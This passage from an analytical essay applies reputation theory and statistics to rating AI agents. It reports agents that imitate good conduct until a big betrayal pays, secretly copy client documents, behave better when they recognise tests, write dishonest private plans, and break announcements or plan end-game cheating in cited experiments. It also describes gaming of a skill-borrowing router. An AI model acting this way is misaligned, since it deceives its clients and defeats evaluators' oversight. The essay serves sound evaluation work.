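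A small doubt is enough to break this chain. Kreps and colleagues suppose that the partner gives a small probability to the agent being a type that can only play Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A selfish agent that defected first would show that it was not this type, and both players would defect from then on. It therefore imitates Tit-for-Tat until near the end. Let $q$ be the probability of Tit-for-Tat, $a$ the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and $b$ the payoff from cooperating against a defector. The selfish agent is certain to keep imitating while the number of rounds left is more than

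$$\frac{2a - 4b + 2q}{q}$$

With the payoffs above and $q = 0.1$, this is 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the partner would learn nothing about the agent's type from at least the first 928. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are not tight, so the imitation could last longer. Andreoni and Miller tested this model in an experiment with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and report that it appears to predict their play well.

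### When the evidence finally arrives

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how an observer's estimate changes as the end of a series of encounters approaches. In the model, a chain store faces one possible competitor in each of a series of markets. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it gets, say, 0.5 if the store shares the market and −0.5 if the store fights. The store gets 0 from sharing, loses 1 by fighting, and earns more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

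An ordinary store would rather share any single market than fight over it, but competitors suspect that this store may enjoy fighting. The reputation at stake is for toughness, not cooperation, but the logic of imitation is the same. If competitors start with a probability of 0.1 that the store enjoys fighting, Kreps and Wilson's formulas give these figures:

| Markets left | Estimate before entry | Chance that an ordinary store fights | Likelihood ratio of a fight | Estimate after a fight |
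|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 78% | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 33% | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 33% | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | unlimited | 1.00 |

With five or more markets left, competitors stay out because they expect even an ordinary store to fight, so a fight would reveal nothing about which kind of store it is. The competitor in the fourth-from-last market also stays out, so the estimate is still 0.10 when three markets remain. By then an ordinary store has few later markets to protect and sometimes shares the market, so a fight is evidence that the store is not ordinary. Even if competitors see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is not ordinary, they stay out while more than ten markets remain.

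A store that cares too little about the future doesn't benefit from imitation. An ordinary store gives in the first time a competitor enters if a market without a competitor is worth 2 to it and it values each market less than a third as much as the one before.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach similar conclusions with a model in which competitors suspect that the store may follow a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. A store that follows no such rule loses money each time it fights, but it fights early competitors to discourage later ones. The more often it can use its reputation, the more losses it will accept to protect it. Good conduct is therefore weakest as evidence when the agent expects a lot of future business from whoever is watching.

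### Why some reputations fade

The last section described a firm that could build a reputation by always exerting high effort, even though low effort earned it more in any single period. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove that in a game with the same payoffs, an ordinary firm would not keep this up forever if customers see only noisy signs of its effort. In every equilibrium, if the firm is ordinary, the probability customers assign to it being the committed type, which always exerts high effort, eventually falls to zero.

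For example, suppose a firm is either ordinary or committed to working hard. If customers expected an ordinary firm to work hard every time, a bad result would be equally likely from either type and would not change their estimate of which type they face. The ordinary firm would then lose nothing by slacking. It must therefore slack at least some of the time, so its results will be slightly worse on average than the committed type's, and customers will notice the difference after seeing enough results.

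A firm with a strong reputation also loses little by slacking. Suppose, as in the last section, that high effort gives good results 90% of the time and low effort 50%, and that customers are 99% sure the firm is committed. Even if they expect an ordinary firm to exert low effort, one bad result lowers their estimate only to 95%. They keep buying the customised product, and the firm gains an extra point by saving effort.

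The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Every result must be possible after every level of effort, so that no single result exposes the firm.
- Over many periods, the frequencies of the results must reveal what the firm is doing.
- Customers must have a single best response to the committed type, and an ordinary firm must be able to gain by departing from the committed type's conduct when customers respond that way.
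- The firm must keep the same type throughout.

If customers could see effort directly, one lapse would prove that the firm was not the committed type. An ordinary firm could then stay honest indefinitely for fear of losing its reputation at once. A reputation can also last if the firm's type may change, because customers never become certain about the current type. This could apply to an AI agent whose maker sometimes replaces the underlying model.

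The theorem doesn't establish how quickly a reputation fades. If an ordinary firm slacked with one customer in ten, 86% of its results would be good instead of 90%. Each result would provide about 0.012 bits of evidence on average, so customers who were 99% sure of the firm would need about 570 results to get back to even odds. Until then, its reputation could earn the firm as much as the amount calculated in the last section.

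The second condition is a problem for the law firm. If the contract-checking agent secretly keeps copies, the contracts it returns may look the same as if it had not. Clients would then find no evidence of the copying in those contracts, and the agent could keep its reputation for confidentiality.

### Betrayals too rare to see

An agent can also escape notice by betraying its clients very rarely. Suppose one type of agent never leaks a document and another leaks one in every 1,000 contracts, at random. Even if the law firm could detect every leak, a contract without one would multiply the odds in favour of the first type by only 1/0.999. It takes about 693 clean contracts to double those odds:

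$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.999} \approx 693$$

An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability that the agent never leaks at 2/3. A single leak would reduce that probability to zero.

The observer can instead calculate which leak rates a clean record rules out. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ contracts in a row without a leak is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the rate. When $n$ is large, the bound is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

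| Clean contracts | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 leaker has a clean record | Probability that the agent never leaks, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 0.52 |
| 693 | 0.43% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% | 0.73 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 0.99 |

If the leak rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. A leak rate that one client can accept may still be too high for an agent with a million clients.

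The rule also assumes that the observed contracts are a fair sample of the ones the observer cares about. They may not be if the agent steals only when the prize is large. If the firm has sent it 3,000 routine leases, the 0.1% bound applies to routine leases, not to a confidential merger. If ten of the 3,000 contracts had instead been sensitive enough to steal, the record would rule out only leak rates above 26% for such contracts.

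### What AI agents have done in experiments

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do what they announce. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds, with instructions to maximise their own outcome. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move. Each agent then saw all the moves and gave the others trust scores from 1 to 5 to use in its next plan.

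When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements varied greatly from game to game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in a game where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 61.9%, in a game where one player must pay or everyone loses |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, in the same lowest-effort game | 96.7%, in a game where diners split a restaurant bill |
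| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, in a game where overfishing ruins a lake | 98.6%, in a game where a bar is fun only if fewer than half attend |

An observer who had seen Claude play only the lowest-effort game would have seen 1,000 honest announcements in a row. Using the rule of three, the observer would estimate that Claude breaks fewer than 0.3% of its announcements, which is correct for that game but far too low for the others.

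In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. But breaking an announcement was not always uncooperative. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but ordered the expensive meal. When Claude and GPT played that game together, they learned to announce their expensive orders truthfully. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although neither model became more generous.

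These results show that honesty in one situation is a poor guide to honesty in another. Every agent's moves became public after each round, so the results don't show how the models behave when nobody is watching. The written plans may not reflect what produced the moves, and Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates they report as estimates for systems in ordinary use.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online market in which GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers. Sellers were told to maximise profit over ten rounds. They could make a good product for $4 or a bad one for $2, and advertise either as good. A good product sold as good earned the seller $4, while a bad one sold as good earned $6. Buyers learned the quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

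Before the sellers acted, the experimenters asked about their intentions. Every seller's answers showed an intention to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and about 63% of the time the answers also showed an intention to return under a new identity. On average, about 46 of the 357 products sold in each run were bad ones advertised as good.

The selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model also plans to cheat at the end, but this market did not really test whether reputation restrains sellers. Prices were fixed and buyers could afford everything on offer, so ratings affected neither sales nor prices. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every sale from the first round. The sellers may not have realised this, because their instructions warned that buyers might not be able to afford everything. Their stated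 intentions also don't prove what they would have done. The study used a single, older model and only five runs per condition.

### Tests that the agent can't recognise

If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, the observer can try to make tests look like ordinary work. Suppose an imitator cooperates 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 50% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will cooperate in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of them. The next table shows how many tests the observer would need, on average, to go from even odds to 99 to 1 that a cooperative agent isn't this imitator.

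| Share of tests the imitator recognises | Its cooperation rate in tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5 |
| Half | 70% | 40 |
| 80% | 82% | 184 |
| All | 90% | no number is enough |

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the result does not show that a model would notice a test unprompted or behave differently if it did. Newer models may recognise tests more easily.

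The law firm can avoid designing special tests by choosing what to check after the agent has finished. If a lawyer waits until all the contracts are back and then rereads a random sample, the agent can't know which ones to do carefully. This check would still miss secret copying.

### Raising the stakes and limiting exposure

A test reveals little when betraying the observer would not benefit the agent. An imitator that expects ten more jobs worth 1 each has no reason to give them up for a one-time gain of 1.5, so a hundred small trials may all have a likelihood ratio of 1. A larger temptation could distinguish an imitator from a cooperative agent. Suppose an imitator would give in to it 80% of the time and a cooperative agent 1% of the time. If the agent resists, the odds that it is cooperative rise by a factor of 0.99/0.2, or about 5. An observer whose estimate of the probability of cooperation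 had stayed at 0.83 through the small trials would raise it to 0.96.

The bait has to look real without exposing anyone to harm. The law firm could invent a whole merger, just as it could plant an invented detail in the earlier example, but it should not use a client's actual secrets. If the agent suspects the merger is fake, its good behaviour is again uninformative.

Gradual exposure is safer than a large early test because the client has less to lose if it misjudges the agent. But gradual exposure also suits an agent that behaves well on small jobs while waiting for a big one to exploit. In Lei and colleagues' simulation, the sellers' answers showed an intention to use this tactic about 23% of the time. To make the tactic unprofitable, the client should never let the agent gain more from one betrayal than it could expect to gain from continuing to behave well. The client should therefore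 entrust the agent with more as their expected future business grows, and with less as the contract nears its end.

The firm can also avoid announcing which job will be the last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation is possible even among selfish players if the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge. The argument that selfish players will always defect starts from the last round and works backwards, so it holds only if both players know exactly when that round is, know that the other knows, and so on.

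### Bonds and other evidence

A deposit can keep an agent honest even when its conduct is weak evidence of its motives. In a second version of their market, Lei and colleagues let sellers back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit. For $1, a buyer could challenge the claim and collect the deposit if it was false. If $p$ is the chance that a buyer challenges a false claim, cheating earns the seller $6 − 8p$ dollars on average, compared with $4 for an honest sale, so honesty pays better whenever $p$ is above 1/4.

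When deposits were available, the average number of bad products sold as good fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both sellers' profits and buyers' gains rose. Deposits had less effect in a later test where sellers received messages about a price war. The average was 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

An agent's willingness to put down a deposit can also be evidence that it is honest, because an honest agent gets the money back while a cheat expects to lose it. However, an imitator that plans to behave until the deposit expires will offer one too. The firm also can't collect on a betrayal it can't prove, so a deposit does little to prevent secret copying unless the firm can trace leaks.

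The observer may also be able to read the agent's private plans instead of relying on its conduct. In Shi and colleagues' study, an observer who did so would have foreseen most of the broken announcements in the worst games. But when GPT-5.2 broke announcements in the game that needed a volunteer, only 4.5% of the breaches appeared in its plans. An agent might also stop writing its plans honestly if it learned that someone was reading them.

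Sometimes the firm can make betrayal impossible, so it doesn't need to know the agent's motives. It could run the agent on its own computers with no outside connection and delete everything when the job is done. The agent might still want to copy the contracts, but it would have no way to keep or send them.

### When imitation is good enough

An agent that imitates cooperation still does the work. If it checks contracts well for three years to protect its reputation, its clients still benefit from those checks. An observer who only wants to predict how the agent will do its next job under the same conditions may not need to know whether it is sincere.

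The reputation models support this reply. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so those rounds can make up only a small share of a long game. They also show that even a partner who knows the agent is selfish will cooperate, as long as the agent isn't sure that the partner knows, because both gain from continuing.

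But the number of betrayals matters less when a single one can cost more than all the good conduct was worth. Suppose the agent saves the law firm $100 on each of 1,000 contracts, or $100,000 in total, and a leaked merger would cost the firm $5 million. A 2% chance of one leak cancels the gain. For routine leases that are already public, the firm can hire an imitator and lose very little if the good behaviour ends. Before sending the agent documents about a merger, the firm needs to know what the agent would do if a betrayal were worth more to it than the firm's future business.

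## What one rating can tell many people

So far, the law firm has judged the contract-checking agent for its own use. A rating service might judge it for a million clients at once. A doubt small enough for each client to ignore can then be serious for the clients as a group.

### A doubt that everyone shares

Suppose a million people each rely on an agent that has a 99% chance of being cooperative. The expected number who get an uncooperative agent is 10,000, whether they use separately drawn agents or all share one. With separately drawn agents, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.01), or about 100, so the number will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. With a shared agent, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets an uncooperative agent and a 1% chance that everybody does.

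Suppose an uncooperative agent costs each client it serves $1,000, and an insurer covers the losses. If each client has a separate agent, the total loss is about $10 million, give or take $100,000, and the insurer can cover it by charging each client slightly more than $10. If all the clients share one agent, the same premium usually leaves the insurer with a $10 million profit, but there is a 1% chance that it owes $1 billion.

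When one agent serves many clients, the randomness of its single acts averages out, but the doubt about its type doesn't, because every client has the same agent. With the running example's rates, a cooperative agent that serves a million clients once each refuses about 100,000 of them, give or take 300, and an uncooperative agent refuses about 500,000, give or take 500. The average, weighted by the 99% and 1% chances of the two types, is 104,000, but the actual number will almost never be close to that.

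Agents with different names can also fail together if they run on the same language model. If $n$ agents each have a probability $p$ of being uncooperative, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of the number of uncooperative agents is

$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation for a million agents from about 100 to about 10,000. A client who spreads its work over several agents should therefore ask what those agents have in common.

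One advantage of a shared agent is that the first client it harms can warn the others. This helps if the harm is visible and happens to a few clients at a time, but not if the agent behaves well until it can betray all of its clients at once.

### The next act and the next million

An agent with a million clients also performs a million acts, and a good forecast of the next act says little about all of them. Suppose an observer starts with the uniform prior and sees $n$ acts without a lapse. The probability that the next $m$ acts will also be clean is

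$$\frac{\int_0^1 x^{n+m}\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^n\,dx} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 100 clean acts, this gives 101/102, or 0.99, for the next act. For the next million it gives 101/1,000,101, or about 0.0001.

The second figure is so low partly because the uniform prior spreads probability over all cooperation rates from 0 to 1, which leaves zero probability that the agent never defects. Harold Jeffreys objected to using such a prior for scientific laws because no amount of evidence could then make a law without exceptions probable.

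An observer who thinks an agent might never defect can give that possibility a prior probability $w$ and spread the rest uniformly over defection rates from 0 to 1. An agent that never defects is certain to produce 100 clean acts, while their probability is 1/101 under the uniform part of the prior. Observing 100 clean acts therefore multiplies the odds that the agent never defects by 101. The next table shows the probability of further clean acts for three values of $w$.

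| Further acts, all clean | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.01$ | $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.505 | 0.918 |

Three observers with these priors would almost agree about the next act, but their forecasts of a million acts without a lapse would range from nearly impossible to very likely. The 100 acts can't settle the disagreement because they are compatible with a lapse rate as high as 3%, by the rule of three, and also with a rate of one in ten million.

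When the record is short, long-run assurance therefore comes mostly from the prior, and whoever offers it should say what the prior is based on. A good reason to give weight to "never defects" would be that the agent can't defect, for example because it runs on the client's own computers with no outside connection. Good conduct alone doesn't justify more weight, because the formula already includes it.

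### How high a rating has to be

Suppose a client gains $G$ if the agent cooperates and loses $L$ if it doesn't, compared with not using the agent at all. If $p$ is the probability that the agent cooperates, relying on it is worthwhile on average when $pG > (1-p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9. If it is 999 times the gain, the threshold is 0.999. Here are some jobs that each save a client $100:

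| Job | Loss if the agent fails | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A lease that is already public | $300 | 0.75 |
| A lease with a deadline | $900 | 0.9 |
| A contract with trade secrets | $99,900 | 0.999 |
| A confidential merger | $5 million | 0.99998 |

No single pass mark can suit all of these clients. If the agent's probability of cooperating is 0.97, the client with the deadline gains $70 on average by using it, and the client with trade secrets loses $2,900. A service that passes agents at 0.95 would mislead the second client, and one that passes them at 0.999 would deny the first client a useful agent. Publishing the probability itself lets each client apply its own threshold.

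The probability has to refer to the event that causes the loss. In the running example, an agent that is 99% likely to be cooperative will cooperate on the next act with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896. This is below the threshold of 0.9 for the client with the deadline, so that client shouldn't use the agent, even though a rating of 0.99 looks high enough.

The formula also leaves out what happens to other clients. Suppose a failure costs a client $5,000 to repair, which gives a threshold of 0.98. If the agent fails everyone at once, there may not be enough lawyers to do the repairs, and the cost may rise to $10,000. The threshold is then 0.9901, and an agent with a probability of 0.99 no longer meets it. A client can't work out the right threshold without knowing how many others rely on the same agent.

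### One rating, or one for each skill

A single rating also hides differences between tasks. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied when it is better to rate an agent separately for each skill. They used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated apps for payments, music, notes and so on. The agents combined four language models, including GPT-4o, with four ways of organising their work. Xia and Wang compared three ways of choosing an agent for each of 168 tasks:

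| Choice of agent | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The best agent overall | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each task, known only afterwards | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing an agent by app helped a little. The best agent for phone tasks was different from the best ones for payments and music. But the comparison scores each choice on the same records used to make it, so choosing by app could hardly have come out worse, and some of the gain may be luck. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.01.

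The drawback of separate ratings is that each one rests on less evidence. Xia and Wang's remedy is to borrow evidence from related skills at a discount. If an agent has $n_{k'}$ results on skill $k'$ with an average score of $o_{k'}$, its estimated score on skill $k$ is

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{\sum_{k'} W_{k,k'}\, n_{k'}\, o_{k'}}{\sum_{k'} W_{k,k'}\, n_{k'}}$$

The weight $W$ is 1 for the skill itself and smaller, such as 0.1, for related skills. Suppose the contract-checking agent did well on 18 of 20 leases but only one of two mergers. Its merger record alone gives a merger rating of 0.5, and counting leases and mergers equally gives 0.86. Counting each lease as a tenth of a merger gives (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2), or 0.70.

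In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing evidence from related skills worked best when agents differed widely, evidence was scarce and the related skills were in fact correlated. With one past result per skill, the chosen agent fell short of the best available one by 0.107 on average with borrowing and 0.176 without it. One overall rating was enough when agents were much alike, and separate ratings worked without borrowing when every skill had plenty of evidence. Borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse.

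Agents can also abuse borrowing. An agent that has checked one lease perfectly and no mergers gets a merger estimate of (0.1 × 1)/0.1 = 1. The discount cancels, so the agent goes to the top of the merger list. In the AppWorld data, Xia and Wang showed that an attacker with perfect results on the notes app and none on the phone app would win the phone tasks. The router would then fall short of the best agent by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

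Only one of the four defences tested stopped this attack. That defence was to borrow nothing for an agent with no direct results on the skill. An attacker can get around it by failing one phone task and completing 64 notes tasks, which gives an estimate of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. Another possible defence is to add the beta rating's two imaginary outcomes. One borrowed success would then raise the merger estimate only from 0.5 to 0.52, but 64 would still raise it to 0.88.

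*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes a related system in which an agent earns reputation by topic from the agents that use it. In tests with 50 agents, attacks, including laundering a reputation from one topic to another, reduced the accuracy of the top five search results by at most 4 percentage points. The tests were small and come from the system's own developer.

Xia and Wang measured competence, using results a program could check. Willingness may not carry over between tasks in the same way. If the agent leaked a routine lease, the law firm would have a strong reason not to send it a merger. Years of handling leases without a leak would be a much weaker reason to trust it with a merger, because the leases may never have been worth stealing.

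### When raters copy one another

A service that collects ratings from many people may have very little evidence if those people looked at earlier ratings before giving their own. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues described how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly.

Suppose law firms decide one after another whether to use an agent that is equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative. Each firm runs its own trial, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. The firm can see what earlier firms decided but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own trial.

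If the first two firms accept the agent, the third can infer that both had good trials, so the odds that the agent is cooperative are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. A bad trial of its own would reduce the odds only to 2.3 to 1, so the third firm accepts the agent regardless of its own trial's result. The fourth firm therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. After a thousand acceptances, the probability that the agent is cooperative is still only 0.84. About 16% of uncooperative agents would end up with every later firm accepting them.

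If the firms published their trial results instead of their decisions, a thousand trials would almost never mislead anyone. A cascade is also easy to break, because one audit with a likelihood ratio of more than 5.4 against the agent would outweigh all thousand acceptances.

Real raters may copy each other more or less than this model predicts, and ordinary records don't show how much they copy. *When Sheep Shop* (West, 2018) explains that products with high early ratings may get high later ratings simply because they are good. The paper therefore compares the same product on two websites where the first ratings happened to differ.

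In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied 101,281 comments on a news website over five months, randomly raising the ratings of some, lowering others and leaving the rest alone. Raising a comment's rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate it positively. This is a relative increase, so if 5% of viewers would normally have rated it positively, 6.6% would do so after the change. The effect accumulated, and the raised comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Lowering a rating had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it with extra positive votes.

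If ratings of agents work like votes on comments, a dishonest agent could therefore gain more by inflating its own early ratings than by attacking a rival's. But the effect may not carry over to agents. It appeared for comments on politics, culture and business but not on economics, IT or general news. According to MIT News, the sociologist Duncan Watts, then at Microsoft Research, asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site. In the experiment, some of the effect also came from more people voting, not only from people changing their minds.

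More ratings don't always correct an early bias. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model a rater whose published rating is a mixture of their own opinion $r$ and the average $x$ on display, with weight $\lambda$ on the average. Over time, the average settles at

$$R^* = \mu - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda, r)}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\lambda]}$$

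where $\mu$ is the average that independent raters would produce. If people with good and bad opinions are equally easy to influence, the covariance is zero and the ratings eventually correct themselves.

But suppose 80% of clients have a perfect experience and 20% a terrible one. The satisfied clients give the displayed average a weight of 0.2, while the dissatisfied ones assume they were unlucky and give it a weight of 0.8. The rating then settles at 0.94 instead of the true average of 0.8, however many clients there are.

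The outcome can also depend on who rates first. In a simulation by Kontalexi and colleagues, the same 10,000 raters with polarised opinions produced one of two very different averages depending on the order in which they rated. In their model, this can't happen if people give the displayed average less weight the further it is from their own opinion. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show how real raters behave.

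Software that exchanges opinions may have similar problems. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) simulated agents that tell each other how honest they think other agents are. Each agent keeps only a compressed summary of what it has heard. The simulations produced echo chambers and group opinions that stopped changing, although Enßlin and colleagues warn that some effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices.

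A rating service can reduce copying by asking clients for their ratings before it shows them the average. It can also ask about specific facts, such as whether the work arrived on time, instead of asking for an overall opinion.

### Giving a public rating too much weight

People may rely too heavily on a public rating even when nobody copies anyone else. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want to be right but also to stay close to what others do. A law firm might want both if its clients would forgive a mistake that every firm made but not one that it made alone.

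In their model, each firm sees a public rating and its own private trial. The precision of each is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, written $\alpha$ for the public rating and $\beta$ for the trial. If $r$ is the weight a firm gives to matching others, it gives the public rating a weight of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}$$

With equal precision and $r = 0.75$, the weight on the public rating is 0.8. A firm that cared only about accuracy would give it a weight of 0.5. The extra weight is rational for each firm, because the public rating is also the best guide to what others will do. But any error in the public rating then affects all the firms' decisions more strongly.

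The table shows the average squared error of the firms' decisions when $r = 0.75$, scaled so that relying on private trials alone gives 1.

| Precision of the public rating, compared with a private trial | Error when firms want to match others | Error if firms cared only about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No public rating | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| One half | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 0.50 |

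A poor public rating can therefore be worse than none, but Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, points out that the harmful range is narrow. Making public information more precise does harm only if the variance of its errors is more than eight times that of a private signal's errors, and for most values of $r$ the ratio has to be higher still. Economists had taken this possible harm as an argument against openness by central banks, whose information is unlikely to be that inaccurate.

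Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accept these conclusions in a reply, but add that publishing can still be worse than silence over a wider range. To be no worse than silence, the public rating must be at least $2r - 1$ times as precise as a private trial, which is 0.9 times when $r$ is 0.95. The original model also assumes that public and private errors are independent, which may not be true if everyone shares the same mistaken view. A rating service that knows little about an agent is more likely than a central bank to fall below these limits, especially if some clients have long experience with the agent.

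Other models give different answers. In Hellwig's (2005) *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, public announcements always improve welfare. Morris and Shin assume that matching others has no value to society as a whole. That assumption may be wrong if firms using the same agent can share tools or warn each other of problems.

Cornand and Heinemann (2014), in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, found that people in the laboratory give public information more weight than private information, but less than the theory predicts. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* adds that people who want to match others also pay more attention to public information in the first place, and its experiment found this effect, though again weaker than predicted.

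Morris and colleagues also warn that a central bank that successfully shapes market opinion learns less from watching the market. A rating service has the same problem if it treats an agent's growing number of clients as evidence of the agent's quality. If those clients came because of the rating, the service is counting its own opinion twice.

### Scores that change conduct

Displaying a score can also change how the people or agents it rates behave. Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019), in *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, tested this with 30 people in groups of six. They played repeated rounds of the Trust Game described earlier and could send up to 10 units each time. In different versions of the game, players saw their partner's trust score, a fixed name such as "Mr. Black", both or neither. Software calculated the scores from past play.

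| What players saw | Senders who sent nothing | Receivers who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| Name | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Score | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| Both | 12.7% | 4.5% |

When scores were shown, senders sent more of their 10 units on average (95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.5 more units), and receivers returned a larger share. Showing names had about the same effect, and showing both had no significant additional effect. Senders' cooperation fell over time only when players saw neither scores nor names.

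Players knew their partner's score and knew their partner could see theirs, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The sample was small, and players in the same group influenced each other. Still, the result suggests that a score can improve the conduct it is supposed to measure. If so, an agent's record from before its score was displayed may underestimate how well it will behave afterwards, and its later record may not predict how it would behave unobserved.

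Ignat and colleagues cite a field experiment in which buyers paid an established seller with a good reputation 8.1% more on average than a new seller for the same item. An agent with a high score therefore has more to lose by cheating, but the higher price also gives agents a reason to fake their scores.

### What to publish with the number

A single number is easy to use, and people do use it. In Ignat and colleagues' experiment, a partner's score predicted how much senders sent only when the senders could see the score. But a single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on or which jobs it covers. It may also be hard to act on, as it was for the language models in the TASMAN negotiations when they had scores but no instructions for using them.

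A range shows how precisely the observer knows the agent's rate of good conduct. If 118 of 120 contracts went well, the beta rating is 0.975, and the rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.94 and 0.99. Showing this uncertainty may not reduce readers' trust much. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, numerical ranges around facts in the news reduced people's trust in those facts only slightly, and less than vague verbal warnings did. The experiments didn't involve ratings of agents, though, and people who trust a range may still misuse it.

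Evidence counts let readers do their own calculation, but readers can misuse them. In 2017, Derek Powell and colleagues reported that shoppers tended to prefer the product with more reviews even when both products had poor ratings. They should have done the opposite, because more reviews make it more certain that a poorly rated product is bad.

If the rating is a probability that the agent is cooperative, the rater can publish the likelihood ratio and the prior separately. Readers can then apply the likelihood ratio to their own priors, as the two observers in the running example did, without accidentally adopting the rater's prior.

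A rating's conditions of validity are the version of the agent, the tasks and the stakes that its evidence covers. Readers may overlook these conditions, since users of the TRUSTe seals described earlier seemed to treat a narrow promise about privacy as a general sign of good conduct. Putting the main condition in the rating's name, such as "routine leases only", might help more than listing it on another page, but this would need testing.

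An expiry date on a rating is a reminder that agents change. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.99 probability of being reliable, and each month there is a 2% chance of a change that lowers the probability to 0.5. A client who requires a probability of at least 0.95 should stop relying on the rating after four months, and one who requires at least 0.9 should stop after ten. A single expiry date will therefore be too late for some clients and too early for others. The rater can avoid this by publishing how fast the rating should fall, and can withdraw the rating at once if the maker replaces the model.

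For the contract-checking agent, a rating service might publish something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chance that the next routine lease goes well | 0.975 (95% range 0.94 to 0.99) |
| Evidence | 118 of 120 leases went well, and a lawyer reread all of them |
| Not covered | Mergers, and whether the agent keeps copies |
| Version | The one in use during the test, with no rating for later versions |
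| Review date | Three months after the test |
| Shared risk | 4,000 other firms use this agent, and a fault could affect all of them at once |

The last entry matters most to an insurer or a regulator. A rating of 0.99 can mean that 1% of clients will have a serious problem, or that there is a 1% chance that all of them will. A rater who knows which meaning applies should state it.
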